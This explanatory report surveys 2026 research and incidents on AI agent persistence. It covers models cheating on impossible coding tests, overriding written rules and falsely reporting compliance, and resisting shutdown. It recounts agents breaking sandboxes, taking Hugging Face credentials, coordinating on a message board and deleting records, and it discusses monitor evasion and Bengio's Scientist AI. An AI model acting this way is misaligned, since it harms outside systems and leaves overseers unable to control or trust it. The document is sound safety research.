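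In the runs with persistence, the instructions told the agent to see the task through to completion, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Lee and colleagues tested 12 models with downloadable weights in 13,968 runs, including controls. On average, the models broke the rule at these rates:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
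| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Persistence raised the rate of rule violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the increase was statistically significant in 14. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the violation rate for rules in documents rose from 64.9% to 89.7%.

Reminders to keep working explain at most half of the extra violations. Lee and colleagues examined the 439 cases in which an agent broke the rule only with persistence, and in half of them the agent broke it before receiving any reminder. In a further test, the software sent only an automated notice, without telling the agent to continue. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the violation rate was then about the same as without persistence. The instruction to finish therefore seems to have caused most of the increase.

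Because the model, task and rule stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that pushing an agent harder towards its goal makes it break more rules. But Lee and colleagues added persistence through instructions and software, and persistence acquired in training might have a different effect. An agent given an emphatic order to finish also learns what the user cares about most. *ImpossibleBench* tested a different kind of persistence and offers weaker support. Letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

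### Where the rule appears and how clear it is

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, moving a rule from the user's instructions to an internal document increased violations more than adding persistence did. The move raised the violation rate by 27.5 percentage points without persistence, and adding persistence raised it by 11.4 points when the rule was in a document.

The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. In 87 of 98 such violations that an AI judge examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. They apparently gave more weight to the person who assigned the work than to the organisation's written procedures, even though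 that person had no authority to waive the rule.

The organisation also could not rely on the agents to report what they had done. In 12 of the 20 violations examined, Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors read transcripts of successful cheating, and the monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

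Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple tasks. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions didn't ask them to pass the tests. This matters because the loosest instructions asked for a program that both followed the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that cheated under them was obeying part of what they asked. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions helped much less, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

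Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also found that prohibitions help but don't always work. They built eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In another, the file describing one of the model's tasks was empty, and the model could either invent an answer or report the problem. Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced its use by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales test but changed less in the coding tests. Like *ImpossibleBench*, the coding tests included incorrect test cases.

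Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguous wording explains why some models resist shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, first reported in 2025, tested 13 models and found that several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions explain the behaviour. The company's researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told it that complying with shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

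This explanation doesn't fit every model. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the original account of the experiments, the clearest prompt said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which is consistent with the extra weight that Lee and colleagues' agents gave to users.

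DeepMind's reply weakens the case that these models have a general drive to preserve themselves, but it does less to counter the claim that pursuing a task can lead a model to circumvent a barrier. DeepMind's explanation is that Gemini removed an obstacle to its task because it misjudged which instruction took priority.

Some models also break fewer rules when they have an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task for human attention and end the run. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that a fallback option greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but made no difference to exploits by other models or slightly increased them. Breaking a rule may therefore sometimes be just a way to end the task,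 though this evidently isn't true of every model.

### Stronger models and more RL

In Zhong and colleagues' tests, more capable models generally cheated more. Claude models were an exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and other training.

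Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models. In three pairs, developers had made the second model by giving the first RL training in reasoning. In the fourth, the first model had already learned from examples of reasoning, and developers made the second by adding RL and preference-based training. In every pair, the second model exploited the tests more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would have become between 13% and 27%.

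The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. This fits the earlier account of how reward strengthens exploits, since these models' RL training included many coding and mathematics problems with automatic checks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models were reusing exploits that training had rewarded or RL had changed their reasoning more generally. Some of the models without RL struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tests to exploit them, so part of the increase is due to the RL-trained models being more capable.

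The amount of reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at different reasoning settings exploited the tests more with high effort than with low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates of exploitation with no reasoning.

Newer models don't consistently break more rules. Li and colleagues compared models from nine product families with their predecessors from 2025. The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

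Model size is also a poor guide to the rate. In the same benchmark, gpt-oss-120b had a higher rate (36.2%) than the smaller gpt-oss-20b (28.8%). Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview had a lower rate (28.8%) than Qwen3.6-27B (43.8%).

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the developer seemed to matter more than size. Without persistence, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta broke document rules in 50–66% of runs, while those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and the developer of the GLM models did so in 0.5–6.2%. Google's Gemma 4 31B was in the first group and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was in the second, although they are similar in size. These comparisons suggest that training can make models much more likely to follow rules without making them smaller, but they don't show which part of training does this.

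### Anecdotes, controls and motives

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on misbehaving models often repeats old mistakes from the study of animals. In the 1970s, researchers thought that apes were learning human language, partly because of anecdotes such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

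Summerfield and colleagues discuss, among other examples, Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". In a fictional company, a model with an assigned objective learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed the employee over it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's account, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They conclude that the study shows models can behave this way, but provides little evidence of how often they would do so in less contrived conditions.

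They also object to describing a model's response to conflicting instructions as evidence of a sinister motive. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also gives it information suggesting that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between the two. They argue that some studies present much the same conflict in a more menacing story.

*Unfinished-Bench* avoids many of these problems. It compares matched runs, uses software to check for violations, and sets ordinary office tasks in which nothing threatens the model. Its results show that a conflict between a goal and a rule can be enough to cause violations, even with no threat of replacement or opportunity for blackmail.

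The criticism applies more to Li and colleagues, who use the label "proactive deception" for 30 pairs of runs in which an agent broke the constraints under the softer instructions but not under a direct order. Each pair contains only two runs, so ordinary variation could account for some of these cases, and the design doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. When models judged their own runs afterwards, seven of the 11 with violations rated at least 82% of them as unethical. Ignorance of ethics is therefore unlikely to explain most of the violations, but a model that recognises misconduct in a finished record may not have chosen it knowingly.

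Summerfield and colleagues argue that an anecdote is not enough to reveal a worst case. When a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, they say, only a pattern of such calls can distinguish cheating from a mistake. But they accept that models are changing quickly and that running every possible control could delay a study until its results matter less.

Another reply is that a model can cause harm by following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues agree, but find this much less worrying than a model that forms malign goals of its own, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions knows which rules apply. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, the user had left and the rule was often in a document, so an agent could break it while trying to do what the user had asked.

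### A search for sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for sabotage and found none. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. Their tasks included preparing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some scenarios that model was the one doing the work. An AI judge flagged a small share of runs as possible sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms.

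Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help. Some of their refusals included the statement that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without human oversight. Making the research about a different model had no overall effect on how often they refused.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and 50% of *ImpossibleBench*'s contradictory SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions. The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviours. A model may rarely work against its assigned task by sabotaging research, yet often pursue a task too far by cheating on a coding test.

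The absence of sabotage is also limited evidence about how these models behave in real use, because they sometimes suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rates for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. When asked directly, models found it hard to tell simulated versions of ordinary coding tasks from real ones, but they recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

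Claude Opus 4.7 broke no constraints in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, but a sample this small can't rule out occasional violations. A model that broke constraints in 8.8% of such scenarios would still have a 2.5% chance of breaking none in 40.

### When the task is to break in

In capability tests, breaking in is the assigned task, so the results show only whether a model can do it. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

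The company network was a demanding target in some ways. Its design had passed a security review and it had no intentionally planted way in, according to the abstract of the full report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that the public version could break into a real company's network.

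Progress has nevertheless been rapid. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the much harder network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Allowing for the small number of runs, 12 successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% under these conditions.

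This high rate makes any tendency to attack networks unasked more consequential. Judging by their records, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail in an attempt on a network like this one, and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably succeed. The rate is not evidence that either model has such a tendency, and none of the propensity experiments described above included them.

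## What happened when persistent models met real security barriers in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real systems outside their test environments. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed similar behaviour in its own tests. Nobody designed these incidents as experiments, so most lack a comparison group. In one case, however, OpenAI had already seen earlier models encounter the same restriction.

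### A model that kept trying

OpenAI trained an internal model to work unattended for very long periods, and the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited, monitored use of it within the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models that reached the limits of their isolated environment "would simply stop and return to the user". This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the environment.

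In one internal OpenAI test, a model worked on a task from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. The model had been told to post results only to an internal messaging channel, and its isolated environment blocked outside access, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit publicly. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the isolation and submitted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

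This is close to a direct comparison because the models had the same task and contradictory instructions, and the same kind of restriction. The main reported difference is that the new model kept looking for a weakness. However skilled a model is, it will not find a weakness that takes an hour to find if it stops the first time it is blocked.

But the new model was also more capable than the earlier ones. OpenAI writes that the earlier models were less persistent and that they did not manage to find a weakness, so some of them may have looked for one and failed. Its account gives no rates, so "often" could cover a wide range of frequencies.

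The model also had contradictory instructions, which complicates the case. It followed a public document over its operator, whereas the agents in Lee and colleagues' experiment followed the user's request over a written rule. In both cases, the agents followed the instruction that let them complete more of the task.

Forgetting may explain some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. Forgetting can't explain another case, in which the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

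OpenAI paused access to the model, retrained it, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of its actions. The company then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

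### The Hugging Face incident

The more serious case began on 8 July, when OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity evaluations that included ExploitGym. This benchmark has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, in environments isolated from the internet.

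The agents exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

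OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The message board that the agents improvised provides specific evidence of persistence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Fortune (2026) reports that the benchmark's builders had suspected that a few tasks were impossible. The models came to the same conclusion, which appears to have motivated them to cheat.

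Part of this difference may be due to time, since an agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task has longer to come across a message board. But it has that extra time only if it doesn't give up, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely did. The agents behind most of the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and some turned to riskier strategies as their effort increased.

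Many agents kept working after they had what they needed, some of them for days. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra work did not raise their scores. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

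An agent trying only to complete the assigned exercise would have had little reason to study the scorer. These agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score, which is closer to Bengio's prediction than to Turner's view that trained agents do not usually seek reward. But they were pursuing the score on the current task, which is a much narrower goal than securing reward indefinitely.

Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found that elaborate forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them, as in the earlier example of a coding model that learns to exploit its tests. Fortune (2026) reported in July that METR had been unable to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities with confidence because the model attempted to cheat so often.

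OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication also arose from training, when models generalised from exercises in which they were allowed to work as a team. During the incident, it made repeated attempts more effective, because each agent could use what the others discovered.

Some agents then stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. In one case, an agent held back from an action it considered unauthorised but went ahead after another agent told it to. This looks more like goal drift than strong goal-directedness. Menon and colleagues observed similar drift when a model took over another agent's record, but here the agents drifted towards more dangerous behaviour.

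Other agents in the same evaluation found the message board and declined to take part, on the grounds that the activity was unethical or unauthorised. Some objected to particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with production ChatGPT's instructions and software, though a rate that started at 10% could still leave several cases in 10,000 runs. This is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on the model's working conditions as well as its weights. It doesn't establish whether the model became more respectful of limits or just put less effort into the task.

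OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". "Amplify" seems the right word because persistence gave agents more opportunities to cross a limit, but some agents met the same limit and treated it as a reason to stop.

### Anthropic changes its mind

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each model had to retrieve hidden data from a machine in a fictional scenario. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

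The models therefore had no technical barrier to defeat. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs the model). It believed the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the simulation.

Anthropic soon dropped this view. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as failures of both security and alignment. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. By then it had found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

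| Model | How it interpreted the situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Took data from the company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Affected 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database |
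| Internal research model | Investigated whether the internet was real and at first decided it was a replica | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realised they were real |

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. A reckless model in this sense is persistent but gives too little weight to the damage it might do.

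To test what the models were responding to, Anthropic restarted them from points within the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most of the repeated runs.

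The Opus 4.6 case resembles the experiments in which models broke fewer rules once they had an acceptable way to end a task. Opus 4.6 tried to stop but had no way to, so its later break-ins are weak evidence that it was determined to succeed.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

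### An open connection with limits

Mythos 5 also behaved worst in AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so the only barrier between them and outsiders was the intended scope of the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

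In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried to retrieve the hidden data by permitted means. When that failed, it tried to trick an uninvolved software developer into accepting malicious code. It continued after a reviewer objected and stopped only when the run reached its length limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The developer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

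Some tasks were faulty because their instructions prohibited the intended route to the answer. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack by the forbidden route in seven of the 10 runs with such instructions. *ImpossibleBench* deliberately creates a similar conflict between following instructions and completing the task.

AISI later repeated the evaluation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by claiming, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a sincere belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain the attacks. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

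Newer models behaved much better in both Anthropic's and AISI's assessments. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If AISI's doubt is justified, part of the fall from 80% to 30% may also reflect better recognition of tests, and that fall would be a poor guide to what the newer models would do with a real open connection.

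### Obedience, bad training or bad tests?

The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the model need not have had malicious goals of its own, but said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

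Woodward was right about where the goal came from, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's later findings mostly support him. But OpenAI had asked its agents to attack a particular piece of software, not Hugging Face. Some agents recognised the difference and declined to continue, so the instructions did not force the others to go on. None of these incidents came close to "rogue" in Bengio's sense, but Hobbhahn used the word for behaviour that went far beyond what the developers intended.

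Another explanation is that training taught the models to value success too much. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay from July, argues that training models to act as agents gives them goals based on succeeding at tasks, and that the incident is a textbook case of a model pursuing such goals in unintended ways. Anthropic tested a version of this idea by training a large model on 80 of its real training environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its environment and attacked internal and external systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

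This experiment is the best evidence about training because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself. It is also more realistic than Jose and Stastny's experiment, which used artificial programming problems, because its environments came from real training. However, Anthropic chose all 80 environments because models could cheat in them. When it reviewed its normal training environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10% for problems of any kind. The experiment therefore shows the effect training can have when it offers far more opportunities to cheat than normal.

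The explanation also fits some of the incidents better than others. OpenAI saw cheating increase during training, but Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning of Anthropic's models but did not become more common as training went on.

The remaining explanation is that the developers ran bad tests. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world completely. Stephen Casper of Harvard University thought the environment was neither well isolated nor well monitored. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it wasn't running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning during these evaluations, and that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. According to The Record, AISI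 said its own design choices had enabled the behaviour in its tests "to some degree".

Poor configuration let the agents reach outsiders. It also helps explain why some tried, because an impossible task or a false statement about internet access can lead an agent to look for other routes. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment.

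Configuration can't be the whole explanation, though, because models in the same series of tests behaved differently. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. The other must have been one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, because the five remaining models took no such actions in their 44 runs combined. These numbers are small, and the mix of tasks may have varied between models, but the wide gap suggests that the model itself mattered. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

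Persistence probably helped the models get around security barriers in both of OpenAI's cases. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of this, because the models there left through an open connection, and the difficulty was getting them to stop once they were outside.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents circumvent barriers in ordinary work, because nearly all of them come from cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into something. Anthropic points out that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, it found no further incident of similar severity. This is some evidence that such incidents have been rare, but the search covered only transcripts with signs of internet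 access, and it cannot show what models that never had an open route would have done with one.

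## Can goal-directedness be limited while keeping the system useful?

Monitoring and isolation don't make an agent less persistent, but developers could change the agent itself. Yoshua Bengio favours the most radical change. In his May 2023 essay, he wrote that the safest kind of AI he could imagine had no agency at all. In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, he argued that such behaviour was not inevitable and that effective governance and a different way of training could correct it. Other researchers accept that systems will act, and try to limit which goals the systems pursue or how far they pursue them.

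### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, and would not choose actions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Of the three properties they consider necessary for dangerous agency, they keep intelligence, minimise affordances and try to eliminate goal-directedness.

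The world model gives each theory T a weight that depends on how well it explains the data D and how simple it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T).

P(T), the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions, using these weights. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is

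P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive.

Suppose a company asks whether deleting an old folder would destroy important data. On one theory the folder is a spare copy, and the chance of harm is 1%. On another it is the only backup, and the chance is 60%. Both explain the evidence equally well, but the first takes one bit less to state, so it gets a weight of 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. The answer is

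2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 60% ≈ 21%.

A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network can score just as well by assigning all the probability to one explanation.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues would train it with an objective that has a single optimum, which the network reaches only by giving exactly the right probability for every question. At that optimum, its answers cannot be slanted. The world model can generate as many practice examples as computing power allows. More computing power should therefore bring the network closer to the optimum, whereas they argue that it makes goal-seeking systems more dangerous.

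This guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power, so real training could miss good theories altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for these theories to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that developers would also need to prepare the training data by separating facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what somebody wrote. A plea from a worker desperate to keep a job would enter the data as something a person wrote, and the system would have to explain why they wrote it. A language model would instead learn to continue the plea, and might learn the desperation too.

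An accurate prediction can change what happens. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas the bank may survive if the system announces that it is safe. Either forecast could be correct once published, so the system could choose the outcome without ever being wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. That question has one answer, but the answer may be wrong once customers read it. A second copy of the system would therefore estimate whether releasing the answer could cause harm.

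### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues accept that agency might emerge in a system that only answers questions. One danger is that a system rewarded for being right in the long run could learn to make the world more predictable. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The proposed remedy is to train on a fixed set of data and never reward the system for the effects of its answers.

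Agents also need to keep track of their goals over time. Scientist AI would start afresh with every question, so the same question would always get the same answer. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question, so Bengio and colleagues would either not mention the AI in the question or stipulate that it is cut off from the world. They would also exclude questions with contradictory conditions, because the probability of an answer given an impossible condition is zero divided by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and the system would again be free to choose.

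A theory in the world model could contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda that added even ten bits to the theory would make it 1,024 times less probable, and would probably also make its predictions worse. This is reassuring about elaborate plots, but less so about small changes to a theory that already has to describe scheming people, because such a change might need few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues also want more research on this threat.

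Bengio and colleagues' most important concession is that a user could make Scientist AI part of an agent without meaning to. This would happen if the user asked it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carried out the answer, fed back the result and asked again. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block steps that are too likely to cause harm, but add that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical solutions.

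Scaffolding already puts today's language models in such a loop, and an honest predictor's suggestions could lead the scaffolded system around a barrier in the same way. The predictor on its own does not value any outcome, so the argument that goals lead to circumvention does not apply to it. In the loop, the user supplies a goal, and whether the barrier holds then depends on whether the blocking copy classifies unauthorised access as harm.

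### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its most substantial result so far is a mathematical safety case for the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, bounded the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

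P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is defined by sorting randomly initialised predictors into groups with about the same training error, then taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect C to be small because training would never reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. One test is to swap two equally likely futures, which should not change the training signal. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were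 independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure in the example depends almost entirely on independence, though. If one predictor in 100 had a single blind spot that led it to approve every harmful reply, the share would be 1%. The theorem follows in a few lines once C and R are defined and C is assumed to be finite, but nobody can compute either number directly in practice. So the safety case is best read as a precise statement of what LawZero needs to show. The case doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

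Experimental evidence is scarce. The safety case states requirements for preparing the data but gives no finished method and leaves empirical validation to future work. An experiment on LawZero's research page found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect artificial disturbances to their internal activity. The result is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

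LawZero now has the means to run larger tests. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026). According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, which is more modest than building a rival to ChatGPT.

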